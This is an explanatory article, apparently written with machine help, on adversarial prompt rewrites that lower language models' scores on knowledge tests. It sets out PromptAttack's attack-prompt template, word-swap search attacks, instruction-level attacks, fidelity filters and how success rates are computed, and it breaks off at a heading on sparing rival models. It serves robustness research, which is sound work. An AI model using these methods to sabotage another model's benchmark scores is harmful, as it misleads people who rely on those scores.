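# Adversarial prompt rewrites and content-preserving changes in tests of what language models know

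## What does a knowledge test measure, and what can be changed in its prompts?

A knowledge test is a benchmark of factual or academic questions with known right answers, usually multiple choice, that developers and outside testers use to score language models. Readers commonly treat the score, which is the percentage of right answers, as a measure of how much a model knows. But the same model can score lower when someone rewrites the prompts, the texts that present the questions. Some researchers search for rewrites that make a particular model fail, a method called an attack. Others choose a list of changes beforehand, such as typos or a different layout, and apply it to every question regardless of the model's answers. Both kinds of study report a loss of accuracy, and it is easy to quote one kind of result as if it were the other.

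Studies in this area often use two tests, MMLU and GPQA. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, from free online sources such as practice exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and they estimated that experts would score about 90%. GPQA has 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access got 34% right and domain experts 65%. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts missed, has become a standard test of leading models.

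The best models now score close to the maximum on GPQA. According to *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in November 2023, against an expert baseline of 70%, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because it was saturated. A saturated test is little help in telling which leading model knows more, but it is still useful in studies of rewriting, because the model answers nearly every item correctly and a rewrite could make it fail.

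### The parts of a prompt

Take the question "Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest year?", with the options Venus, Mercury, Mars and Jupiter. The right answer is Mercury, which goes round the Sun in 88 Earth days. In the format that Hendrycks and colleagues devised for MMLU, the item has these parts:

| Part | In the planet item | Changes one could make |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy. | Reword it, misspell it, add a persona |
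| Question | Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest year? | Misspell it, paraphrase it, ask something else |
| Options | (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Jupiter | Reorder, relabel or reword them |
| Closing cue | Answer: | Add a space or a line break |
| Answer key (the model never sees it) | B | Must follow any change in the order of the options or in what the question asks |
| Reading rule (the model never sees it) | The most probable of the letters A, B, C and D | Read the letter out of the model's text instead |

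Up to five solved questions can stand between the instruction and the question, to show the model the format.

Tests differ in how they read a model's answer. Hendrycks and colleagues take whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability, so the model always gives some answer. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, let the model write a single token (a word or piece of a word), take the first valid letter in it, and count an output with no valid letter as wrong. A model that was about to write "The answer is Mercury" loses the point, because its one token is "The". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a search pattern that picks the chosen letter out of the model's text. A rewrite that nudges a model towards full sentences could therefore lower its score under one rule but not under another.

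Settings like these can change a score even without an attacker. Epoch AI, a research group, ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond 16 times and got a mean of 55%, compared with the announced 65%. It attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often do not report their prompts.

Strictly, the test measures how often a model produces the letter in the answer key, given one wording of the prompt and one rule for reading the model's answer. Knowledge is the main cause of a high score, but luck also contributes. A model that knew 73% of the answers on a four-option test and guessed blindly at the rest would score about 80%. About seven of those points would come from lucky guesses, each with a three in four chance of being wrong if the model guessed again.

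Studies also differ in which part they rewrite. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) leave the questions alone and perturb only the instruction, which they call the "prompt", a narrower use of the word than usual. They do this because a damaged instruction can worsen the answers to every question that follows it, while a damaged question affects only its own answer. Dubrovsky and colleagues allow changes to both the instruction and the question but keep the options fixed.

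### Three rewrites of one question

Any change to the text of a prompt is a perturbation, whatever its purpose. Here are three for the planet item:

- A typo: "Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest yaer?"
- A paraphrase: "Which planet in the Solar System takes the least time to orbit the Sun?"
- A change of one word: "Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day?"

The typo and the paraphrase are content-preserving because they leave Mercury as the right answer and keep everything a reader needs to reach it. Changing "year" to "day" is content-altering because it makes Jupiter the right answer, since Jupiter turns once in about ten hours, faster than any of the other three. The paraphrase replaces half the sentence, while the content-altering change replaces only one short word, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it preserves the question's content. This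 is a problem for automatic checks that count changed words.

### Accuracy, attack success rate and relative drop

Clean accuracy is the score on the unaltered test:

clean accuracy = items answered correctly ÷ all items

Papers on attacks usually lead with a different number. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, introduced PromptAttack, a method in which the victim model (the one whose score the attack tries to lower) writes the misleading inputs itself. They count only items that the model had right to begin with:

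attack success rate = items right before the attack and wrong after it ÷ items right before the attack

The restriction is sensible, since an attack should get no credit for errors the model was making anyway. Zhu and colleagues compare whole scores instead:

relative performance drop = 1 − (accuracy after the attack ÷ clean accuracy)

Zhu and colleagues prefer a relative figure because models and tasks start from different levels. A loss of ten points is a relative drop of 11% from a starting score of 90%, but 25% from a starting score of 40%. The figure is negative when the rewritten prompt works better than the original. They report an average drop of −3% for GPT-4 on one language-inference dataset, using prompts they had optimised against ChatGPT.

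These numbers can be converted into one another if we assume that the items a model got wrong before the attack stay wrong. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 80% and an attack on it has a success rate of 48%. Of every 100 items, the model first got 80 right, and the attack turns 48% of those, or 38.4, into errors. Accuracy after the attack is therefore 41.6%. The score has fallen by 38.4 percentage points, and the relative drop is 48%, the same as the attack success rate.

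Without the proviso the formula has a second term:

accuracy after the attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) + (1 − clean accuracy) × share of wrong answers that become right

If a quarter of the 20 wrong answers became correct by chance, accuracy after the attack would be 46.6% and the relative drop about 42%, while the attack success rate would still be 48%. An attack that changes only the questions the model already answers correctly avoids this difference, because no wrong answers can become correct. A fixed set of typos applied to the whole test can turn wrong answers into correct ones, so the relative drop can differ from the attack success rate. On a saturated test the difference is nearly zero, because the model gets very few questions wrong.

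The 80% in this example is made up, but the 48% comes from Xu and colleagues, who report an average attack success rate of 48.34% for the strongest version of their method against GPT-3.5. They measured it on tasks from GLUE, an older collection that includes judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. The 41.6% therefore only illustrates the arithmetic and is not a measurement of GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU or GPQA under attack.

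These attacks succeed when the model picks a wrong answer, and the model's developer forbids none of the possible answers. Jailbreaks, by contrast, are prompts written to elicit output the developer has forbidden, such as private data or dangerous instructions.

Two unrelated methods are called PromptAttack, which can confuse anyone searching the literature. The earlier one, from *PromptAttack* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022), places five tokens, mostly gibberish to a reader, after a film or product review in a fill-in-the-blank template. It chooses the tokens using the model's gradients (internal signals that show how each token would shift the prediction) so that models such as BERT and RoBERTa misjudge the sentiment. This requires access to the inside of the model, whereas the 2023 method only requires sending it queries.

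### Content and selection

Two things need settling about any rewrite before its effect on a score means much. Does it preserve the content? And did somebody keep it because the model failed on it? Keeping a rewrite for that reason is adversarial selection. The answers are independent of each other, which gives four combinations:

| | Kept whatever the model answers | Kept because the model failed |
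|---|---|---|
| **Content preserved** | Write "yaer" for "year" and record the answer, right or wrong | Try ten paraphrases and keep the one on which the model answers Venus |
| **Content altered** | Write "day" for "year" and change the key to Jupiter | Write "day" for "year", leave the key at Mercury, and keep the rewrite because the model answers Jupiter |

Published studies fall into all four boxes, some of them into more than one. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) preserves the content and does not search for failures. It applies typos, stray spaces, padding characters and paraphrases to MMLU, GPQA and other benchmarks, and requires that a change neither alter the right answer nor remove information needed to reach it. Its main results do involve some selection, because for each group of changes they report only the change that caused the largest drop in the model's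 performance. This is a worst case, though a much milder one than choosing the worst rewrite separately for every question.

Dubrovsky and colleagues select rewrites that make a model fail. For each of 285 MMLU questions, they had standard attack software try one edit after another until the target model answered wrongly or the candidates ran out. Automatic similarity constraints are supposed to preserve the meaning, but the researchers note that swapping words can subtly alter it, so some of their rewrites may belong in the box below. In one variant, they kept an edit only if the target model failed and two other models still gave the original answer, because they wanted attacks that harm one competitor's model and not the others. This condition also works as a rough check on content, because changing "year" to "day" should lead any model that knows some astronomy, including the reference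 models, to answer Jupiter instead of the original answer.

Changing a prompt's content is a valid way to build a test when the changes aren't selected for making the model fail. AA-Symmetry, an evaluation run by Artificial Analysis, checks a model's decisions after moving the options, rewording them, or negating the question. Moving and rewording the options preserve the content, while negating the question changes it, but the test is still valid if the answer key changes to match.

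Scores in the remaining box are misleading. A model that reads "shortest day" and answers Jupiter has understood the question and knows the fact, but its answer is wrong under the old key. Such cases get into tests unintentionally. In a human study by Zhu and colleagues, at least 85% of participants found the rewritten instructions acceptable, but the researchers concede that some of the instructions had drifted from their intended meaning.

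Bad rewrites distort the results more than their share would suggest, because an attack keeps only the rewrites that appear to make the model fail. Suppose an attack produces ten rewrites of the planet question, nine of them faithful and one with "day" in place of "year". A model that knows the answers to both versions says Mercury nine times and Jupiter once. The attack keeps only the Jupiter case and records it as a success, so the only rewrite in the results is the defective one. A better model makes fewer real errors for the attack to find, so a larger share of its recorded failures will tend to be of this sort.

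Even when every rewrite is faithful, selecting the ones that cause failures changes what the failure rate measures. Suppose each paraphrase has a 5% chance of changing a model's right answer to a wrong one, independently of the others. A study that applies one paraphrase per question will find that 5% of the right answers are lost. An attack that can try ten paraphrases per question and keep any failure will succeed on about 40% of the questions the model originally got right, with the same model and the same sort of paraphrase. The 5% rate estimates how often a user would lose a right answer by happening to word the question differently, while the 40% rate estimates how often someone with ten attempts and a way to check each answer can find a wording that fails. The second rate would rise with more attempts.

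## How does PromptAttack make a model write the inputs that defeat it?

Xu and colleagues give the victim model a test item with its correct answer and tell it to rewrite the item so that the meaning stays the same but the answer changes. They then give the same model the rewrite as an ordinary test question.

PromptAttack needs only the ordinary paid interface to a model. Earlier attack software has to run a model on the researchers' own machines and try many substitutions on it. Xu and colleagues estimate that this took 50 seconds per item for AdvGLUE and 330 for AdvGLUE++, the two collections of adversarial rewrites they use as baselines. PromptAttack took about two seconds per item against GPT-3.5.

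### The attack prompt

One of the published examples starts from a film review in GLUE. The review begins "the only excitement comes when the credits finally roll" and goes on to the pleasure of leaving the theatre. Its label is negative. The attack prompt built around it has three parts, in this order:

1. The original input gives the review and its true label, negative.
2. The attack objective asks for a new sentence that meets two conditions. The meaning must stay unchanged, and the new sentence "should be classified as positive".
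3. The attack guidance gives one editing instruction, here to add at most two characters to the end of the sentence, and tells the model to output only the new sentence.

GPT-3.5 returned the review with a smiley, ":)", at the end. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether the tone was positive or negative. It answered "negative" for the original and "positive" for the version with the smiley. "Negative" is still the better answer, because the words describe a film whose best moment is its end. However, a smiley expresses a feeling and could sway a human reader too.

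If a task has more than two labels, the objective lists all the wrong ones, joined by "or". When a GLUE task uses a pair of texts, PromptAttack rewrites only one of them. For example, if the task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, it rewrites the premise.

### Nine instructions and two ways to strengthen them

The editing instruction is the part of the prompt that varies. Xu and colleagues wrote nine instructions, three each for changing characters, words and whole sentences. They tested each one alone against GPT-3.5, and the table gives its average attack success rate over the GLUE datasets.

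| Level | Editing instruction | Success rate | Success rate with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Put typos in up to two words | 10.09% | 10.05% |
| Character | Change up to two letters | 14.60% | 16.58% |
| Character | Add up to two characters at the end | 8.85% | 10.37% |
| Word | Swap up to two words for synonyms | 3.23% | 6.76% |
| Word | Delete up to two words that add nothing to the meaning | 5.31% | 8.41% |
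| Word | Add up to two neutral words | 9.67% | 13.36% |
| Sentence | Append a random handle such as @fasuv3 | 13.70% | 15.23% |
| Sentence | Paraphrase | 9.57% | 14.96% |
| Sentence | Change the syntax | 11.75% | 16.99% |

Several of these instructions come from older attacks. The typo instructions follow TextBugger, a program that finds the important words in a text and misspells them. The random handle comes from CheckList, a set of test templates for language software.

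The last column shows the few-shot variant, which adds five pairs of sentences to the attack guidance. Each pair has an original sentence and a version edited as the instruction requires. The examples helped most with film reviews, where the success rate of the syntax instruction rose from 17.55% to 48.87%. On each of the other datasets, that rate changed by less than three percentage points.

In the ensemble variant, the model rewrites each item nine times, once per instruction, and the researchers test every rewrite. Among the rewrites that fool the model, they keep the one most similar to the original. If none fools it, the attack fails on that item and they keep the original. Both of the paper's main versions of PromptAttack, one with the five examples and one without, use this adversarial selection with nine attempts per item.

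### The fidelity filter

A model can ignore the condition about meaning, so Xu and colleagues pass the rewrites through a fidelity filter, which works as follows:

filtered text = the rewrite, if its word modification ratio ≤ τ₁ and its BERTScore ≥ τ₂; otherwise the original

A rejected rewrite therefore counts as a failed attack, because the filter puts back a text that the model had already answered correctly.

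The word modification ratio is the percentage of words that an edit changes. The 15% limit comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced AdvGLUE. Xu and colleagues apply it to the character and word instructions, where it is stricter than the instructions themselves, since an edit to two words exceeds 15% in any sentence of thirteen words or fewer. They set no effective limit for the sentence instructions (τ₁ = 100%), because a good paraphrase may replace nearly every word.

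BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, as judged by another language model. RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. The product of two vectors is 1 if they are identical and lower the less alike they are. The score then takes three steps:

p = the average, over the words of the original, of each word's best match in the rewrite

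q = the average, over the words of the rewrite, of each word's best match in the original

BERTScore = 2pq ÷ (p + q)

A rewrite that drops part of the original lowers p, and one that adds new material lowers q.

Changing "year" to "day" in the planet question alters one of its ten words, so the word modification ratio is 10%. If the nine unchanged words match perfectly and "year" matches "day" at 0.6, a made-up value, then p and q are both (9 + 0.6) ÷ 10 = 0.96, and so is the BERTScore. In a real calculation, the other nine vectors would shift a little because their context has changed. Because the score averages over all the words, changing one lowers it only slightly, even when that word determines the answer.

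The threshold τ₂ ranges from 0.924 to 0.938 across datasets. Each value is the average BERTScore of the AdvGLUE examples for that dataset, so PromptAttack's rewrites must be at least as similar to the originals as an older attack's rewrites are on average. The threshold does not mark the point at which people start to see a different meaning, and some AdvGLUE examples must fall below it because it is their average.

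### Results on GLUE

Xu and colleagues tested five types of task from GLUE:

- judging whether a film review is positive or negative
- deciding whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates
- deciding whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither
- deciding whether one sentence from a news text follows from another
- deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question

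The premise-and-hypothesis task comes in two versions, so the averages cover six datasets. The victim models were Meta's open models Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. All the figures describe 2023 models doing classification. The researchers did not run PromptAttack on MMLU, GPQA or any other knowledge test.

The two baselines, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, are fixed collections. Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE by running 14 attack methods on GLUE items. For the automatic word and sentence attacks, they targeted BERT and RoBERTa models, kept rewrites that fooled several of them, and had crowdworkers remove those that no longer carried the original label. AdvGLUE++ contains character and word edits aimed at three open chat models from 2023, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. Xu and colleagues describe it as unfiltered. They applied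 the 15% word limit to AdvGLUE++ but no BERTScore threshold, and left AdvGLUE unchanged.

Average attack success rates were as follows:

| Victim model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | PromptAttack, ensemble | PromptAttack, ensemble with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 37.58% | 9.77% | 50.82% | 40.08% |
| Llama2-13B | 40.76% | 10.36% | 63.20% | 61.80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.51% | 6.64% | 42.54% | 48.34% |

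On GPT-3.5, the strongest version of PromptAttack succeeded almost twice as often as AdvGLUE and about seven times as often as AdvGLUE++. PromptAttack had an advantage in this comparison, because it writes new rewrites for the model it attacks and gets nine attempts at each item, while the baselines reuse rewrites made for other models. None of its nine instructions alone reached AdvGLUE's success rate of 25.51%, so its lead over AdvGLUE comes from combining them.

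Film reviews raise the average considerably. The attack with examples succeeded on 75.23% of them, but on the other five datasets its success rate ranged from 36% to 49% and averaged about 43%. The paper is also inconsistent about one of the two premise-and-hypothesis datasets. The success rate is 45.97% in the main results, but the four appendix values that should average to this figure average 56.4%. If the appendix is right, the overall average on GPT-3.5 is about 50%.

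The researchers got those four values by asking for the classification in four ways, with or without solved examples and with or without an assigned role such as "sentiment classifier". For GPT-3.5, the choice changed the success rate by at most about 12 percentage points on any dataset. It mattered far more for Llama2-7B. In the question-and-sentence task, the ensemble attack on that model succeeded on 5% to 7% of items without solved examples in the task prompt and on 83% to 88% with them, so the reported average of 45.62% is far from the rate in either condition.

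Without the filter, PromptAttack with examples reached a success rate of 59.15% on GPT-3.5, and AdvGLUE++ reached 39.23%. The filter removed about a fifth of PromptAttack's successes and about five sixths of those of AdvGLUE++, which widened PromptAttack's lead from 20 points to 42. PromptAttack's rewrites are likely to pass the filter because its instructions limit most edits to a word or two, and for each item the ensemble submits the most similar of the rewrites that worked. For the two Llama models, the unfiltered rates were 72.63% and 83.17%.

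Xu and colleagues also tested some defences on GPT-3.5. One was to block prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. This reduced PromptAttack's average success rate only from 48.34% to 47.72%, probably because a language model's rewrites read like normal text. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised the success rate on film reviews from 76.98% to 85.74%. That result is for a model from early 2023 that reasoned only when prompted to, so it is weak evidence about current models trained to reason before they answer.

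### Does the victim have to be the author?

The transfer tests in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, in which one model answers another model's rewrites, give little support to what the title suggests, that a model is well placed to find its own weak points. GPT-3.5's rewrites fooled Llama2-7B on 64.91% of items, while Llama2-7B's own rewrites fooled it on 50.82% at best. Llama2-7B's rewrites fooled GPT-3.5 on 38.15% of items, not far below the 42.54% for GPT-3.5's own rewrites with the same version of the attack.

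The researchers used a generous definition of transfer. They tried all nine rewrites of an item on the new model and counted a success if any of them fooled it, rather than testing one rewrite that had already fooled the model that wrote it. One set of transfer results also looks doubtful, because the success rates for Llama2-7B's rewrites against Llama2-13B are identical, on all six datasets, to those for Llama2-13B attacking itself. They may have been entered there by mistake.

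When each model writes its own attacks, a low success rate can mean that the model is hard to fool or that it writes poor rewrites. With the five examples in the attack prompt, the success rate against Llama2-7B fell from 50.82% to 40.08%, below GPT-3.5's 48.34%, but Llama2-7B had copied the format of the examples. It returned the original sentence and a new one joined by an arrow, and the filter rejected these outputs. Against GPT-3.5's rewrites, Llama2-7B failed far more often than GPT-3.5 did. Xu and colleagues cite these transfer results in concluding that GPT-3.5 is the more robust model. Testing every model on the same rewrites seems to me a fairer way to rank them than using self-written attacks.

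### Two conditions that conflict

The attack objective requires a sentence that keeps the original meaning but "should be classified as" something else. A review's meaning determines whether it is positive or negative, so a sentence with the same meaning has the same correct label and cannot meet both conditions.

Xu and colleagues clearly intend something more sensible. In the paper they explain that the model should *misclassify* the new sentence. Write y for the label of the original, L(s) for the right label of a new sentence s, and f(s) for the label that the victim gives it. The intended target is then:

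L(s) = y and f(s) ≠ y

These conditions are compatible, and they describe the errors that a robustness test should find. But the template doesn't mention an error or specify who should make it. Read literally, it requires both L(s) = y and L(s) ≠ y. A model can't meet both requirements, and the easiest way to make a negative review "positive" is to make it slightly more positive.

Some of the rewrites that Xu and colleagues display on the project's website do just that:

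- The instruction to change two letters turned "really bad movies" into "really sad movies". The sentence has eleven words, so the word modification ratio is 9%, well within the limit.
- The syntax instruction produced a review in which a dull film now "presents an exhilarating triple-espresso endurance challenge". The original has no "exhilarating" or anything like it.
- A reviewer had joked that a director should keep his ski mask, since robbery might be the only way to pay for his next project. The paraphrase keeps the mask but drops the robbery, so the insult disappears.

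GPT-3.5 called all three "positive", and a human reader could reasonably hesitate over at least the second and third. Other examples on the same page are plain mistakes by the model, which changed its verdict when "just" became "simply", when "dizzy" became "dizxy", and when the handle @kjdjq2 was added to the end of a favorable comment about a film. We can't estimate how common ambiguous cases or plain mistakes are from nine hand-picked examples.

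In the clearest example, Llama2-7B rewrote the review "too much of the humor falls flat" as "too much of the humor resonates deeply", which reverses the meaning and fully meets the demand for a positive label.

The researchers address these problems with the filter. They regard success rates without it as "meaningless", because a changed meaning can justify a changed label. As examples, they quote items from AdvGLUE++ with a BERTScore below 0.85. One turns a headline about the rock band Phish holding its final concert in Vermont into "Rock band Pish clasp fial crnceot in green", which a model could not fairly be blamed for getting wrong.

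I think this reply deals with garbled text but not with the conflict in the objective. The filter measures similarity, but a rewrite can be very similar to the original and still deserve a different label, as when "day" replaces "year". The prompt pushes the model towards a new label while the filter favours small edits, so I would expect small edits that change the correct label to get through. Xu and colleagues report no human check of their rewrites, so we don't know how much of the 48.34% consists of real errors. A simple improvement would be to say in the prompt that the correct label must stay the same and that the aim is for a model to get it wrong.

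The problem would be worse on a knowledge test. For the planet question, the attack prompt would state that the original "is classified as" Mercury and ask for a new question that should be classified as Venus, Mars or Jupiter. The model could do this by changing "year" to "day". When a review is borderline, a slight shift in tone leaves its label open to argument, but the new planet question has a definite right answer that is no longer Mercury.

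### Newer models and factual statements

Xu and colleagues released the rewrites that GPT-3.5 produced, sorted by instruction, so that others can run them on newer models. On their code page, they also mention logs of an attack on Google's Gemini, but they give no success rates for it.

*SelfPrompt* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is related to PromptAttack but closer to a knowledge test, because it uses factual statements instead of GLUE items. The researchers took facts from knowledge graphs, databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Alan Turing, field of work, logic". They left a third of the facts intact, put a wrong subject or object into another third, and gave the rest a wrong relation. The model under test had to classify each statement as one of these three types. It then rewrote the statements to try to cause a wrong classification without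 changing their meaning, and classified the rewrites.

This method has its own filter, which requires fluent text and a minimum similarity between the single vectors that represent each of the two statements. The similarity threshold is 0.60 on a rescaled measure, or about 0.90 before rescaling. For each combination of model, source of facts and way of writing the statements, Pei and colleagues produced 1,000 rewrites that passed the filter.

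The losses were small for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and two of Microsoft's Phi-3. Across 48 comparisons of accuracy before and after the rewriting, the average loss was 3.3 percentage points. On general facts from Wikipedia, for example, the larger Gemma model's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 58.9%. The largest loss was 10.2 points, and accuracy rose in three comparisons.

These losses are not comparable with PromptAttack's 48.34%. Pei and colleagues describe no step that picks the worst of several rewrites for each item, so their design resembles PromptAttack with a single instruction, which had success rates of 3.23% to 16.99% on GPT-3.5. They also report changes in accuracy instead of attack success rates, and the two can differ widely here because the models got many items wrong before the rewrites. On medical facts, the four models started at 38% to 50% accuracy, while guessing among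 three labels gives 33%.

The study also covers GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, for which it gives a robustness score:

robustness = sin(π/2 × A × (1 − C^1.7 ÷ 1.7))

Here C is the accuracy before the attack and A is the accuracy after it. On general facts, with statements built from templates and no examples in the attack prompt, GPT-4o had C = 58.3% and a score of 0.496. Solving for A gives about 43%, a loss of 15 points. GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 60.3% before the attack, and the same calculation gives about 61% after it. Pei and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini is more robust because it came out later. But each model again wrote its own attacks, so GPT-4o may have been better at writing them.

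## Which other attacks rewrite prompts to lower a score?

PromptAttack uses a language model to write a complete rewrite. Most other attacks use a search program that makes small edits to the text and queries the victim model after each one. These programs differ in which part of the prompt they change and where they get their candidate edits.

### Swapping words one at a time

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. The program has to see how confident the model is in each possible answer, but it needs no access to the model's internals. It works as follows:

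1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls. This fall is the word's importance score. If the deletion alone changes the answer, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new answer.
2. Starting with the most important word, and skipping function words such as "the" and "when", it collects up to 50 close synonyms from a set of word vectors built for that purpose.
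3. It discards synonyms that are a different part of speech. It also discards those that change the sentence too much according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that represents a whole sentence as one vector.
4. It tries the remaining synonyms on the victim model. If any of them changes the answer, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

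In the prose description, the similarity check compares the new sentence with the original, but in the pseudocode it uses the version the program has already edited. If the pseudocode is right, several small shifts in meaning could add up to a large one without any of them failing the check.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps this loop but replaces the synonym list, which ignores context, with suggestions from BERT. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, so it can propose words that fit the rest of the sentence. The attack gives BERT the full sentence, including the original word, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would suggest "dog" just as readily. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) also takes its candidates from BERT, but can insert words as well as replace them.

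A word that fits the context can still have a different meaning. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, and Li and colleagues filter out antonyms only when the task is to judge sentiment. In the planet question, "longest" fits as well as "shortest". Jupiter has the longest year of the four planets, so a model that knows the facts would switch from Mercury to Jupiter, and the program would stop and record a successful attack. The importance ranking adds to this risk because the words whose deletion shifts the answer most are likely to be "shortest" and "year", which determine the right answer.

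Both attacks sharply lowered the accuracy of the classifiers of their time. On Yelp reviews, a BERT model's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 6.6% under TextFooler and to 5.1% under BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack changed fewer words than TextFooler (4.1% versus 12.8%) and needed fewer queries per review (273 versus 743). The BERT model had 110 million parameters and only classified reviews.

The same attack can be run with stricter or looser checks. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues accept a synonym only if its similarity to the original word is above 0.7. Zhu and colleagues set the minimum at 0.6, and *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) lists 0.5 for its own runs. Two results for "TextFooler" can therefore come from quite different sets of allowed words.

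Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *In ChatGPT We Trust?*, made an early attempt to run TextFooler on a chat model with factual questions. ChatGPT's interface did not show the model's confidence, so they prompted the model to give a confidence score for each option and used the scores to guide TextFooler's search. They tested the attack on 65 yes/no and multiple-choice questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. TextFooler's success rate averaged 38% across five question sets, compared with 0.4% for an attack that swapped synonyms by fixed rules without using the scores.

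Success rates varied widely around the 38% average. TextFooler succeeded on every yes/no question and on none of the science questions from the ARC set, and it averaged 23% across the four multiple-choice sets. Each set supplied only about 7 to 20 questions. Shen and colleagues also left the model's randomness at its default setting, so it could answer the same prompt differently on a second try. In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about how birds that carry away fruit help a tree. It chose "reproduce" when the verb was "assists" and "conquer" when it was "assist". The missing letter does not change the question, so "conquer" is a real error, but the model's randomness may have caused it rather than the rewrite.

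### Damaging the instruction that all questions share

Zhu and colleagues' PromptRobust, first released as PromptBench, applies these older attacks to the instruction and leaves the questions alone. Write P for the instruction, δ for the change made to it, x for a question with its options and y for the right answer. The search looks for:

the allowed δ that maximises the sum, over all items (x, y), of loss(model's answer to [P + δ, x], y)

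The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the right one. Because one change has to work on the whole set, the program must rerun the items for every candidate change, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that each rewritten instruction takes about 100 passes through the data. To limit the computation, they used 564 MMLU questions, at most ten per subject. For each model they attacked twelve instructions, the three that performed best in each of four styles.

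The table lists the seven attacks. Zhu and colleagues illustrate them on an instruction that begins "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer". The last two columns give the average relative drop in MMLU score across six models, first for all rewrites and then excluding those that human raters found unacceptable.

| Attack | Change to the instruction | Drop, all rewrites | Drop, acceptable rewrites |
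|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Typos, such as "instructorr" | 21% | 18% |
| DeepWordBug | Typos, such as "iestructor" | 12% | 11% |
| TextFooler | Synonyms, such as "prof" for "instructor" | 21% | 19% |
| BERT-Attack | Words proposed by BERT, such as "sum" for "answer" | 40% | 31% |
| CheckList | Ten random letters and digits at the end | 13% | 14% |
| StressTest | A phrase such as "and true is true" at the end | 3% | 3% |
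| Semantic | A version written in another language and translated into English | 20% | 17% |

The average loss by model ranges from 41% for Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, to 4% for GPT-4. Llama 2 lost 28% and ChatGPT 14%. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The Vicuna and GPT-4 figures also need some care in interpretation.

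Vicuna scored only 15% on MMLU with unaltered instructions. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer letter. Vicuna had the worst relative drop, at 41%, but because its score started so low, it lost only about 6 percentage points, while ChatGPT's 14% drop from a score of 63% was a loss of about 9.

GPT-4's figure is low partly because nobody searched for instructions that would make GPT-4 fail. The search would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues gave it the instructions they had made against ChatGPT. They acknowledge that such rewrites transfer poorly from one model to another. In their transfer tests, BERT-Attack instructions made against Google's T5-large lowered that model's scores by an average of 21% over all datasets, while those made against ChatGPT lowered T5-large's scores by only 5%. In the comparison between ChatGPT and GPT-4,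 therefore, only ChatGPT was tested with instructions made against it.

In the acceptability study, five raters compared 100 rewritten instructions with the originals. They did not rate CheckList or StressTest, which only add text at the end. The main text presents the acceptance rate of at least 85% as a share of the subjects, but the appendix describes it as an average over raters and attacks, which makes more sense with only five raters. The raters rejected an MMLU instruction that told the model to answer as "a knowledgeable everybody" and to give its "rebuttal" to the item. They accepted a mathematics instruction that asked the model to "resolve the following mathematical answer", although the original had "question".

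It is unclear how Zhu and colleagues used ratings of 100 instructions to remove the unacceptable ones from a collection of 4,788. The CheckList figure also changed, although the raters had not judged that attack. The last column of the table is best read as a rough check that the drops do not come entirely from garbled instructions.

A rewritten instruction can make it unclear what to do with a question or how to write the answer, even though the correct answer, such as which planet has the shortest year, stays the same. Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that this happened often. They gave GPT-4 damaged instructions together with film reviews from AdvGLUE, the older collection of adversarial rewrites. GPT-4 classified 63.5% of these reviews correctly with a clean instruction and 0% with BERT-Attack instructions. Random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would get about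 half of them right, so GPT-4 had probably stopped giving usable labels or had systematically reversed them. In either case, it could still have been able to tell praise from complaint.

Solved examples in the prompt, which show the model what an answer should look like, also reduced the drop in score. On MMLU, the average drop was 22% to 25% without examples and 14% to 18% with three.

### Lowering one model's score and sparing its rivals

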